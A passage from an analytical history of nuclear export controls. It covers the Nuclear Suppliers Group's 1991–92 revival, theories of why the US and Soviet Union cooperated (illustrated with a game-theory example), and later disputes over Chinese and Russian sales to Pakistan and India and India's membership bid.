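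The inspectors also needed a list of equipment for designing and building the weapon itself, which no export agreement covered. The UN asked each of the five nuclear-weapon states for one expert. Lundy represented the United States, and Vadim Simonenko came from a Soviet weapons laboratory. They spent a week in New York with their British, French and Chinese counterparts and wrote a list, each following his own country's secrecy rules.

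### The meeting in The Hague

By then the suppliers had already met again. According to British files, they met in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991, after a working group in February. Lundy remembers the main meeting as being in February and says 26 countries attended, compared with the 15 that had sent the guidelines to the IAEA in 1978.

The revival was under way before the discovery of Iraq's programme, which Stewart treats as the main reason for it. The Hague meeting came a month before the first inspection, and American officials had been considering a common dual-use list since 1990. Also in 1990, a committee of the NPT review conference called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards. Carlton Thorne, the American official who led the dual-use talks, denied that Iraq had revealed the problem, but he credited the Gulf War with winning the support needed for an early agreement.

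Soviet reactions to the invitation seem contradictory. According to the archive's summary of *Pages 33-35 from FCO 177-95*, the Soviet representative on the IAEA's board in Vienna aggressively questioned the meeting's authority and purpose, objected that the organisers had left out emerging suppliers, and implied that Britain was responsible. The summary of *Pages 73-74 from FCO 177-95* records that when British diplomats asked Moscow directly, they found that the government welcomed the revival and had views close to their own.

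Moscow, like its representative in Vienna, regretted the absence of new suppliers, but it did not treat this as a reason to stay away. The Dutch had assured it that the missing countries would be fully briefed, and it was sending a delegation under the head of the atomic energy ministry's international department. The British summaries do not show whether the representative was speaking without full instructions or Moscow softened its position after he had registered the objection.

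Moscow could reasonably want both stricter rules and a larger group, since suppliers outside the group could undercut the rules. Soviet officials proposed that any country, "responsible or irresponsible", could join by adhering to the guidelines, and they mentioned India, China, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Namibia and Niger. They regarded South Africa and Israel as special cases. They repeated that the Soviet Union would require full-scope safeguards if every other member did.

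These aims were hard to combine because India and Pakistan refused full-scope safeguards for themselves. The group worked by consensus, so as members either could have blocked the rule that Moscow said it supported. Inviting India would also have pleased an important Soviet customer. The group did not adopt the proposal, but it admitted new members one by one and had 29 by June 1993, according to the summary of *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350*.

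### The rules of 1992

In March 1991 France told other governments it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the NPT the following year. Many of the other members already required these safeguards under national policies. At its meeting in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992, the group made them a condition of all significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons. It allowed exceptions for safety and let suppliers honour existing contracts, but expected them to bring those contracts into line as soon as possible.

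The dual-use rules took more work. An American-chaired group held four week-long meetings, ending at Interlaken, Switzerland, in January 1992, and listed about 65 kinds of equipment, material and related technology, including goods useful for designing and building a weapon as well as for making its fuel. Britain's Ministry of Defence worried that members might apply the controls to nuclear-weapon states too and make it harder to buy parts for British warheads.

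Members also agreed to meet at least once a year, exchange information and tell one another when they refused a licence. The refusal notices dealt with the problem Britain had faced over inverters in 1978. A government that refused a suspicious order could now warn all the other members before the buyer tried another company. Delays in circulating the notices later led the group to plan a computer system for them.

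The members did not go beyond "restraint" on enrichment and reprocessing technology, the wording of 1975.

### Export licensing in Moscow

Much less is known about how the Soviet Union applied the rules inside its own government. State agencies handled the exports, and one of them, Techsnab, shipped the heavy water that Hempel's company bought in 1983. Lundy believes the Soviet Union had some control over dual-use goods before 1992, "in a different fashion" from the United States and Britain, but he does not explain how that control worked.

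In the United States, several weapons laboratories might comment on a single export license application, along with the departments of Energy, Defense, Commerce and State and the intelligence agencies. Lundy's colleagues saw no sign of similar consultation in Russia, and he doubts that any of them had ever heard of an actual "Russian export license". They wondered whether anyone beyond a few senior officials in the foreign ministry and Minatom, the atomic energy ministry, knew what Russia had promised. The Soviet Union and then Russia had sent only diplomats to the dual-use talks, while many other countries brought technical experts.

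Lundy knew the Soviet system mainly through conferences and laboratory visits, and a licence may have existed that Americans had not seen. But his account fits the 1985 diversion, in which Soviet exporters kept to the numerical limit and did not detect the buyer behind the orders.

The economic collapse after 1991 gave Russian exporters new reasons to resist export controls. Minatom ran ten closed cities and employed over a million people, and some of its facilities received less than a tenth of their normal budgets. At a conference on a Volga riverboat in June 1993, a man in the audience shouted that Lundy was a "capitalist pig" trying to keep Russia out of world markets. Others said more politely that they were reluctant to restrict exports before they had found any customers.

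In July 1994 the US Department of Energy began negotiating contracts with the Kurchatov Institute, a Moscow research centre independent of Minatom. The institute was to write software to process export applications, translate the American handbook on dual-use goods into Russian, and identify the Russian factories that made items on the group's two lists. Minatom's own institutes began to cooperate only in 1996, four years after Russia accepted the dual-use rules.

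## Why the two rivals agreed

Scholars have offered several reasons why the United States and the Soviet Union accepted common rules for nuclear exports. Both may have wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, including their own allies, or to stop buyers from playing suppliers off against each other. The Soviet Union also feared West Germany, had few foreign sales to lose, and had already helped write a treaty that restricted exports.

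Historians have seen few Soviet records on export policy, so they cannot easily check these explanations against what Soviet leaders told one another. The order in which governments accepted the rules offers another test. The Soviet Union moved ahead of France, an American ally, on almost every question:

| Question | Soviet Union | France |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the NPT | 1970 | 1992 |
| Adopting the trigger list | August 1974 | November 1975, through the London guidelines |
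| Attending the London talks | Agreed by December 1974 | Agreed after American assurances in April 1975 |
| Full-scope safeguards for every buyer | Supported in talks with Britain from 1976 | Accepted in March 1991 |

### Trouble with allies

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, trace the cooperation to the superpowers' experience with their own allies. Until well into the 1960s, they argue, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients acquire nuclear weapons. But after France built a bomb and defied Washington within NATO, and China built one while quarrelling with Moscow, both superpowers became more willing to accept the sacrifices needed to stop others. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states.

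Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model combines two older accounts of the NPT. One treats the treaty as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for civil technology and a promise of disarmament. The other treats it as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers imposed their will. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could realistically coerce only a few countries, so the system needed most others to comply willingly. Those countries would do so only if they expected the superpowers to coerce the holdouts, since a country that kept its promise might otherwise face a nuclear-armed neighbour. The superpowers also had to act together, because if one punished a country for seeking weapons, the other could win it over by offering protection.

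To test the model, Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join the NPT or comply with it. If the model is right, both superpowers should have pressured these states, and neither should have offered them help or reassurance. The data supported these predictions, and Coe and Vaynman concluded that, contrary to earlier studies, the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

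The test is better evidence that the superpowers behaved alike than that trouble with allies was the cause. Two governments with separate reasons for opposing new nuclear powers would have reacted in much the same way. The test also concerns the treaty, not export rules, but the reasoning carries over easily because a supplier that sold without safeguards while its rival insisted on them would be exploiting the rival's restraint.

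The theory implies that the superpowers would agree first and then press reluctant allies, which fits the order of acceptance. Vaynman noted this herself in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015), a set of reviews of new historical work. She called the suppliers' agreement more a compromise between allies than between the superpowers, and cited Kissinger's remark that the Western European allies had been the "most troublesome". She also noted that the historians had written little about the Soviet Union, and asked whether it had negotiated with France and West Germany at all.

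The theory fits the timing less well. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the superpowers finished the NPT in 1968. But the Soviet Union adopted the trigger list only after a test by India, which belonged to neither alliance.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but disagrees about the cause. In his review for Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that the main change was the Soviet Union nearing nuclear parity. While the United States was almost invulnerable, it could strengthen NATO by sharing nuclear weapons with its allies at little risk to itself. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, sharing weapons became much more dangerous, as the Berlin and Cuban crises showed both governments. They wanted to stabilise Europe, and above all to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany. In Nuti's view, cooperation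 against proliferation was partly a result of this change.

This disagreement affects what another pair of rivals would need to reach a similar agreement. If Coe and Vaynman are right, each rival must have learned from its own clients that spreading a technology can backfire, while if Nuti is right, the rivals must be vulnerable to each other and alarmed enough to want a settlement. Both accounts imply that by the early 1970s the two superpowers wanted to limit other countries' weapons, but neither explains why they chose these particular export rules.

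Another reviewer in the same forum, Elisabeth Roehrlich, asked how earlier cooperation fits the theory. The superpowers worked together to create the IAEA between 1953 and 1957 and agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, before China had a bomb.

### Buyers who play suppliers off against each other

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe explains the rules by the structure of the market. She assumes that suppliers mainly want market share. When there are many of them, they compete by offering lower prices, better products and looser conditions. A buyer with ten possible suppliers has 210 ways to choose four of them to compete against one another. The great powers want to stop this competition from spreading weapons, and their best tool is a cartel whose members all apply the same conditions.

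In her theory, their success depends on how many great powers there are and how bitterly those powers compete. A single great power can regulate the market most easily. Two on fairly good terms do next best, followed by several on good terms and then by two bitter rivals. Several bitter rivals do worst.

Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, and compared the trade with the number of states that had or wanted nuclear weapons. Of the ten states that built a bomb between 1945 and 2014, seven did by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one after 1990. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the suppliers began meeting in London.

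She also describes how buyers bargained. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would not tell the Americans whether he had made a deal, and later volunteered details of what the Soviet Union could offer. India eventually got better financing, technology and terms from Washington than Moscow would have given it. Each superpower wanted to sell partly because it feared the other would not do enough to keep India from building a bomb.

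Romania, a member of the Warsaw Pact, provides the best evidence in her article of why Moscow might have wanted common rules. In March 1967 the Romanian prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country would probably build nuclear weapons if it could. That December the Soviet Union offered Romania a power reactor, on condition that it import Soviet fuel and return the spent fuel. Romania escaped these conditions by turning to Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, which competed for the sale. Canada won with an offer so generous that the head of its own reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" The reactors Canada agreed to sell produce more plutonium than the Soviet type.

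The theory explains the order in which suppliers accepted the guidelines, because the great powers have the strongest interest in regulating the market and smaller suppliers have more reason to resist. Its treatment of the rivalry is less convincing. Gheorghe classes 1975 to 1990 as mild rivalry, although relations deteriorated badly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Even then, neither superpower renounced the guidelines. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, whom she quotes, overstates the case when he writes that the superpowers administered the supplier group "without interruption" throughout the Cold War, since it held no full meeting between 1977 and 1991. Many analysts still expect hostility to prevent such cooperation. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), an American study, describes near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia and China as "dim" because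 of their recent behaviour.

Some details in the article also need correcting. Gheorghe writes that the Soviet Union joined the Zangger Committee shortly after 1970, but it stayed out while the members wrote the list, then adopted the list in August 1974. The later date helps her theory slightly, because it puts Soviet acceptance closer to the start of the period she describes as one of milder rivalry. She also credits pressure from both Washington and Moscow with bringing in France and West Germany. The American and British records show American persuasion and concessions, but little sign of Soviet pressure on either country.

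Her cartel is also stricter than the group that the suppliers created. She writes that one member's objection stops a sale, but the group's consensus rule applied to its guidelines, and each government licensed its own exports. In 1978 a French company agreed to supply Romania with hot cells, shielded chambers in which operators can extract plutonium from spent fuel. It offered a much lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. The French and American governments had agreed on common guidelines less than three years earlier.

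Bryan Early (2020) thinks that the gradual growth of treaties and norms against proliferation explains the same trends more simply. Besides the NPT and the supplier groups, he lists nuclear-weapon-free zones, the 1996 test-ban treaty and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requiring all states to control sensitive exports. He also suggests that suppliers sold freely in the 1950s because they did not yet understand the risks, and that they learned from the Indian test. If so, they would be unlikely to sell freely again even if great-power rivalry worsened.

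Early would find Gheorghe's theory more convincing if sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants rose sharply over the 10 to 20 years after 2020. It is hard to tell from the Cold War data whose explanation is right, because better relations, the treaty and the supplier group all came within a few years of one another.

### Fear of West Germany

Soviet fear of a West German bomb shaped the NPT, and some evidence suggests that Moscow cared much less about other countries getting one. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that India's criticism of the treaty irritated Moscow in 1967 and 1968 mainly because it might encourage similar opposition in Bonn. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). He thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one would risk a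 third world war.

The Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in May 1974. Nuti, drawing on Szalontai, gives two reasons, that a nuclear India could help balance China and that West Germany had already signed and ratified the NPT. But West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 2 May 1975. In a letter to the IAEA dated 3 October 1974, six weeks after the one that adopted the trigger list, the Soviet government was still urging the Euratom countries to complete their accession.

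West Germany had not yet ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Moscow adopted the trigger list in August 1974, so listed goods sold to it required safeguards. This may have been one reason Moscow adopted the list, but it would have been a weak one, because West Germany already had an advanced nuclear industry and was about to accept inspections anyway.

Fear of a West German bomb explains little of what the Soviet Union did after ratification. Soviet officials still supported full-scope safeguards in 1976, 1978 and 1991. Gheorghe reports that in the mid-1970s Moscow was negotiating to supply West Germany with highly enriched uranium, which would be odd if it still expected a West German bomb programme. By then, Soviet complaints in the press about West Germany concerned its sales to Brazil.

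### Few sales to lose

The Soviet Union also gave up little by agreeing. It sold mainly to allies that belonged to the NPT, and in 1974 American officials did not regard it as a major exporter. France and West Germany had the most to lose from strict rules, because they were trying to break into a market that American companies had dominated, and enrichment or reprocessing technology made their offers more attractive.

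This explanation best fits the order of acceptance, including the long French and West German resistance to full-scope safeguards. Nicholas Miller, another contributor to the reviews by Gavin and colleagues, also emphasises commercial motives. He contrasts them with the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's theory that states are more likely to share sensitive technology when they cannot project military power over the buyer, share an enemy with it, and have no superpower patron. France and West Germany offered such technology mainly for money, despite their alliance with the United States.

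The low cost of export controls does not fully explain Soviet support for them, because it gave Moscow no positive reason to want rules. It also cannot explain why Canada, which was selling reactors abroad, pressed for the strictest conditions. Miller points out that in 1975 Britain and Canada, both weaker than the United States, wanted tighter controls than Washington did. Canada's experience with India probably influenced its position more than its reactor sales did.

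The Soviet Union cared about nuclear exports. In the mid-1970s it was negotiating to supply power plants to Finland, Japan and North Korea, according to Gheorghe. Its sales grew over the following decade, and it kept to the guidelines in most known cases, though it delivered heavy water to India before an inspection agreement was in force. In 1991, Soviet officials supported both stricter rules and a larger group. If the Soviet Union had agreed to the rules only because it had few sales to lose, it should have lost interest in them as its business grew.

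### The treaty Moscow had sponsored

Article III.2 of the NPT already required the Soviet Union to put safeguards on its nuclear exports, so adopting the trigger list meant accepting a definition of what it had promised to do. The Soviet letter of August 1974 cited that commitment. France had made no such promise, which explains the gap between August 1974 and November 1975.

Even so, the treaty had been in force for more than four years before Moscow wrote the letter. West Germany and the Netherlands adopted the list before they joined the treaty, so a government could accept the rules without being bound by the treaty. The London guidelines went further than the treaty by covering technology, and the Soviet Union agreed to them too.

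We also cannot assume that either superpower felt strictly bound by treaties. In September 1975 the Chinese vice-premier, Ji Dengkui, told a Romanian colleague that Kissinger regarded them as pieces of paper that governments could tear up at any time. This is weak evidence of Kissinger's views, since it comes from a Romanian record of a Chinese official's account. The treaty probably mattered more because it spared the two governments a debate about whether safeguards were necessary. When they discussed exports in 1973, they disagreed about which items to list.

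Something else must explain the timing. Miller, who describes the great powers as "learning on the job", observes that American and Soviet policy advanced mainly after shocks. China's nuclear test preceded the compromises that completed the NPT, and India's preceded the supplier group. The Indian test clearly hurried the Americans and the members of the Zangger Committee. Its effect on Moscow is less certain, since the Soviet Union had declined to criticise it. Moscow may simply have been ready to sign when the others stopped waiting for France.

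### A worked example

An invented example shows how these explanations fit together. Two suppliers sell reactors to the same third countries. If both demand safeguards, they share the market and earn 5 each. If only one drops the condition, it wins sales and earns 8, while the other earns 2. But whenever either supplier drops it, both also suffer a harm, *d*, because a buyer may use the reactor for weapons. If both drop it, they share the market again and each earns 5 minus *d*.

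| | B demands safeguards | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands safeguards** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 2 − *d*, B earns 8 − *d* |
| **A undercuts** | A earns 8 − *d*, B earns 2 − *d* | A earns 5 − *d*, B earns 5 − *d* |

If *d* is 3 or more and A trusts B to demand safeguards, A has no reason to undercut B, because it earns 5 by keeping the rules and at most 5 by breaking them. The same is true of B, so the common rules hold.

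If A instead expects B to undercut, A earns 3 more by undercutting too, whatever the value of *d*. Mutual undercutting is therefore also stable, even though each supplier would earn 1 instead of 5 with *d* at 4. Rivals can be stuck in this position simply because they distrust each other.

If *d* is below 3, each supplier gains by undercutting once, even if it trusts the other. When *d* is 1, for example, undercutting earns 7 instead of 5. The rules can then survive only if the suppliers expect to keep dealing with each other and can retaliate against a breach. If a single breach ends the rules for good, the supplier that cheats gains 2 immediately, then earns 4 instead of 5 in every later round.

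Whether cheating pays depends on how much the supplier values future earnings. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, the present value of 1 unit of earnings received one round later. Losing 1 in every later round has a present value of δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain of 2 from cheating when δ is 2/3 or more. For any *d* between 0 and 3, the minimum discount factor that makes cheating unprofitable is 1 − *d*/3. If *d* is 0, cheating pays no matter how much the supplier values future earnings.

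The calculation assumes that a supplier discovers undercutting at once. If the supplier takes two rounds to discover it, the cheater collects the gain twice, and the minimum discount factor for *d* = 1 rises from about 0.67 to about 0.82. The letters of August 1974 provided no way to check exports. India's reports to the IAEA revealed the Soviet heavy water deliveries of 1976 within weeks, but a secret sale could have gone unnoticed for years.

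The different explanations correspond to different values in this example. For Moscow, the harm was enormous if the buyer was West Germany and apparently modest if it was India, which may help explain why the Soviet Union was careless with its Indian deliveries. The gain from undercutting was probably well below 3 for a supplier that sold mostly to its own allies, so even a modest harm would have made the rules worth keeping. France stood to gain much more. Gheorghe also notes that early suppliers such as France and Canada expected the superpowers to deal with proliferation, so they had less reason to worry about the harm. The treaty, and the two superpowers' record of negotiating it together, gave each some reason to expect the other to keep the rules.

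The example has only two suppliers, so it leaves out France. If a third supplier undercuts them, the harm happens anyway, and each of the other two would earn 3 more by undercutting as well. In reality, each additional unsafeguarded sale would probably add to the harm, so the temptation to undercut would be smaller. But that temptation helps explain why the Americans worked so hard to bring France into the London talks.

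The example also assumes the rules are already set. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon argues that governments must first bargain over which agreement to adopt. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives them more reason to hold out for better terms. Britain and the Soviet Union wanted trigger lists of different lengths, and France held out against full-scope safeguards until 1991. Since France had the least to lose if the talks failed, the guidelines ended up close to what it would accept.

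### Third countries and the American embargo

The earnings in the example come only from sales to third countries, so they do not depend on trade between the two suppliers. The United States could therefore agree on export rules with the Soviet Union while still restricting American exports to it through CoCom.

While the suppliers' talks were taking shape, Kissinger recommended that the United States require the Soviet Union to return depleted uranium, and President Ford approved, according to published State Department documents. Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment, so the rule would have stopped Moscow from keeping the leftovers of foreign uranium that it enriched. The requirement was an American position within CoCom. As far as the summaries of the talks show, Soviet officials never made their cooperation conditional on easing such restrictions.

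The two rivals' reasons are not recorded, but the Soviet Union had its own reactors, enrichment plants and weapons. American restrictions could inconvenience it but not threaten its nuclear industry or stop it from competing abroad. A supplier that depended on its rival for essential equipment might have refused to restrict its own exports until the rival lifted its embargo.

The export rules also required no new inspections of the rivals' own plants. The Soviet Union had refused inspections at home since the early years of the IAEA, arguing that Western powers might exploit the information.

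But the rivalry limited what the two could do together. Nuti concludes from the American and Soviet records that both superpowers relaxed their opposition to proliferation when they had more urgent strategic aims. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear facilities, and Washington overlooked much of Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistan's help. In 1978, before the invasion, Britain had avoided discussing Pakistani purchases with the Soviet Union. The superpowers could keep to a common list without trusting each other with intelligence or agreeing about particular buyers.

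### Conditions for agreement

The evidence supports the following conditions, with the best supported first:

1. **Both rivals expected to be harmed if certain other countries got the bomb.** Every explanation except low cost depends on this, and American and Soviet sources both confirm it. The harm did not have to be equal for every buyer.
2. **The rules applied only to third countries.** Moscow insisted on keeping inspectors out of its own territory, and the two governments agreed on exports while CoCom's restrictions remained in place.
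3. **Agreement cost the rivals little compared with other suppliers.** This fits the order of acceptance best, but the evidence for Soviet motives is circumstantial.
4. **The rivals had already agreed on the principle.** The NPT gave them a shared obligation to define. It helps explain why the Soviet Union accepted the trigger list before France did, but not why it later accepted rules on technology.
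5. **The other main suppliers were likely to join.** This mattered a great deal for the London guidelines, since several governments would not accept stricter terms than France. It mattered less for the trigger list, which the Soviet Union adopted without France.
6. **A shock made delay look dangerous.** India's test brought the negotiations to a head, though it seems to have alarmed the Americans and Canadians more than Moscow.
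7. **Relations between the rivals were fairly good.** The main agreements date from a period of détente, which may have made them easier to reach. The rules survived the hostility of the early 1980s, so good relations were probably not necessary to keep them.

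## China and Russia as members since 1992

Russia took over the Soviet Union's place in the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). China belonged to neither in 1992, when the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. It joined the Zangger Committee in 1997 and the NSG in 2004. Since 1992 Russia has sold reactors and fuel to India, and China has sold reactors to Pakistan, although neither buyer accepts full-scope safeguards. The United States weakened the same rule by persuading the NSG to exempt India in 2008.

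### How China joined

China joined the NPT in 1992, after which Article III.2 required safeguards on its nuclear exports. In 1995 a state company, the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, sold 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory that ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. Such magnets help hold a centrifuge's spinning rotor in place. Article III.2 covers only equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, and China had not yet adopted either group's list of what that meant. The sale was therefore a less clear breach of China's commitments than two opinion pieces, a Taipei Times (2004) editorial and a commentary in Energy Daily, claim. The commentary also complains that American officials declined to rule on whether it was a breach.

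The sale gave Washington grounds for sanctions, and in early 1996 the US government held up new loans for American exports to China. In May China publicly promised not to help nuclear plants closed to inspectors, and the United States dropped the threat. The United States could also offer China access to American reactors. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but American companies could not sell reactors under it until the president certified that China was not helping other countries get the bomb. In October 1997, shortly before President Jiang Zemin visited Washington, China joined the Zangger Committee and promised not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. President Clinton issued the certification in January 1998.

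China wrote these promises into its own law. A 1997 regulation covers nuclear exports, and a 1998 regulation covers dual-use items. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cites these two regulations as the basis of the country's controls. The 1997 regulation allows only designated companies to export and forbids help to plants without IAEA safeguards. This met the Zangger Committee's conditions but not the NSG's rule on full-scope safeguards, and China did not join the NSG until 2004.

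By early 2004 China's control lists resembled the NSG's, and the US State Department's spokesman said Washington had "seen progress", according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. On 4 May, while its application was pending, China agreed to supply Pakistan with a second power reactor at Chashma. Two weeks later the House of Representatives' international relations committee held a hearing on whether China should join. The committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, called China one of the world's "principal sinners" on proliferation. John Wolf (2004), the assistant secretary of state responsible, argued that the NSG now decided the main export control issues and that China, as a supplier, "should face those issues head-on".

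The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China on 28 May 2004 at its annual meeting in Gothenburg (China Daily, *China joins Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2004). All five nuclear-weapon states were now members. The Bush administration repeatedly imposed sanctions on Chinese "entities" but not on the government, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The administration had another reason to avoid a confrontation with Beijing, because it was relying on China to persuade North Korea to give up its nuclear programme.

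### The Chashma reactors

The second Chashma reactor did not break the NSG's rules, because they do not apply to deals a member made before joining. The dispute was over the next two reactors. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, who interviewed officials from several member governments, gives the fullest account in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017).

When China joined, it told the group that it would keep supplying fuel for the two reactors it had already sold to Pakistan, and mentioned no others. In 2006 Pakistani officials said that China intended to sell more reactors but would not announce the sales until the United States and India had completed their own nuclear agreement. In 2010 China said it would supply two more reactors, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, and told the group that an earlier nuclear agreement with Pakistan covered them.

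China was relying on an exemption in the guidelines. The requirement for full-scope safeguards does not apply to agreements or contracts made before 3 April 1992 or, for a country that adhered to the guidelines later, to agreements made before the date it adhered. Because the text mentions "agreements", China could argue that a general cooperation agreement was enough. But if a general agreement exempts reactors that nobody had ordered when the supplier joined, the supplier can keep selling to that buyer indefinitely.

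The United States formally contested China's claim. China never showed the other members a contract for the two reactors. Its 2004 statement also weakens its case, because if China had already committed to supplying more reactors, it would have had good reason to list them then.

The group could not stop the sale, because each member licenses its own exports. Its members could have declared that the sale broke the guidelines only by consensus, so China would have had to agree. By 2017 they had stopped actively pursuing the matter, and China had begun building reactors of its newest model, the Hualong-1, in Pakistan.

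China's sales of the Chashma reactors to Pakistan did not necessarily break the NPT. The IAEA inspects the reactors, so China met Article III.2 as the Zangger Committee interprets it. But the sales conflicted with a principle that China and the treaty's other members adopted at their 1995 conference, which said new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards. That principle was a political commitment, like the NSG's guidelines.

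Hibbs thinks China built reactors in Pakistan mainly for strategic reasons. Pakistan offered China's navy access to ports on the Arabian Sea and had a key role in Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas construction. The China National Nuclear Corporation, the state company that built the reactors, also wanted a record of foreign sales to show other customers.

### The exemption for India

Russia had used the same argument as China. In the late 1990s it planned to sell power reactors to India and claimed that a 1988 agreement covered them. The United States asked for evidence that the agreement included a contract for the reactors. Russia provided none, and the sale went ahead. In 2001 Russia also sent fuel to an American-built power station at Tarapur under a clause that allows exports essential to the safe operation of existing plants. Almost every other member thought these exports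 broke the guidelines, and in 2004 Russia suspended the fuel deliveries.

The American position changed in July 2005, when the United States and India announced plans for nuclear cooperation. American companies could not sell reactors to India unless the NSG made an exception to its rule on full-scope safeguards. The United States first considered asking the group to set conditions that any country outside the NPT could try to meet. It then joined France and Russia, which also hoped to sell to India, in insisting on an exception for India alone. Hibbs suggests the three governments may have feared that Pakistan or Israel would meet general conditions and demand the same treatment.

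In return, India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones, place the civil plants under IAEA safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It also promised to follow the NSG's guidelines and support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. Some members still objected, most prominently Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have no nuclear power stations. After American diplomats put pressure on the doubters, the group agreed to the exception in September 2008. Members may now sell listed goods to India for its inspected civil plants, and they report the sales they approve to one another.

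China could have blocked the exception for India. It had urged the group to follow "non-discrimination", which many members understood as a request to treat Pakistan equally, but it eventually joined the consensus. Hibbs suggests that China may have expected the exception to show that the safeguards rule was no longer absolute, and so to reduce objections to its own sales. The timing supports this, since the new Chashma reactors were announced afterwards, in 2010. But the Pakistani statements of 2006 indicate that China already planned to sell them, so the exception probably made the sales easier to defend rather than causing them.

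| Supplier | Sale | Justification | Response in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power reactors for India, from the late 1990s | An agreement of 1988 | The United States objected; the sale went ahead |
| Russia | Fuel for Tarapur, 2001 | Needed for safe operation | Almost all members thought it broke the rules; Russia suspended supplies in 2004 |
| China | Second Chashma reactor, 2004 | Agreed before China joined | Outside the group's rules |
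| Russia | Fuel for Tarapur, 2006 | Needed for safe operation | Little opposition |
| Any member | Goods for India's inspected civil plants, from 2008 | An exception for India | Consensus, after American pressure |
| China | Third and fourth Chashma reactors, 2010 | An earlier agreement with Pakistan | The United States objected; the sale went ahead |

The United States obtained a formal exception for India, while China and Russia relied on their own interpretations of existing exemptions. The American approach followed the group's procedure and brought some Indian plants under inspection. But it may have damaged the rule more, because it benefited a country that had tested nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. India could also keep its own uranium for uninspected military reactors while importing fuel for its civil ones. China supplied reactors to Pakistan without a comparable exception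 from the group.

### The dispute over India's membership

In 2011 the group began to consider admitting India. According to the group's account, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), one of the factors members consider is whether an applicant is a party to the NPT or an equivalent treaty. This is not a requirement, so supporters could argue that India's other commitments were enough.

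China was at first reluctant but ambiguous about admitting India to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 2015 it would not support India's membership while the United States kept China out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports. In 2016, as the Obama administration pressed for a decision before it left office, China said publicly that India would first have to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, which would have required India to give up its arsenal.

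Other members worried that India, once admitted, would use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, got India to agree in principle not to do this. China still refused to admit India. Some participants and senior Indian diplomats told Hibbs that China's real motive was rivalry with India, which would have cited membership in its campaign for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. China's insistence on the NPT also undermined Pakistan's application, since Pakistan has not joined the treaty either.

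China's objection to admitting India had some substance, since several members without major nuclear industries also believed that India's admission would weaken the NPT. Indian officials had told other suppliers that, as a member, India would try to reverse a 2011 rule that allows enrichment and reprocessing exports only to parties to the treaty. France had already refused to sell India enrichment equipment because of that rule. China blocked India's admission using the same consensus rule that France had used in the 1970s to block full-scope safeguards. In 2026 neither India nor Pakistan was a member.

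### The groups since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine belong to both groups, and either could have blocked decisions after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The NSG still met every year. At its 2022 meeting in Warsaw, within six months of the invasion, members agreed changes to the control lists. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered to the NPT review conference on behalf of Argentina, the group's current chair, reports further changes at the 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings. In 2024 the members also completed a five-year review of the rules on enrichment exports and left them unchanged.

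The changes are mostly narrow and technical. In 2025, for example, the members updated the entry for turboexpanders, which heavy water plants use to cool gas by letting it expand. They lowered the entry's temperature range to reflect how the machines operate and added helium to the entry, according to a May 2026 presentation by the group's chairs. The IAEA published the changes from all three years on 21 April 2026.

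Political disagreements are harder to trace, because the meetings are confidential. The chair's statement after the 2025 meeting in Cape Town mentioned only that members had "exchanged perspectives" on the geopolitical environment, and did not name Russia, Ukraine or any other country (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025). Every member can object to such a text, so the lack of any mention of disputes is weak evidence that relations were good. The agreed list changes are better evidence that technical work continued.

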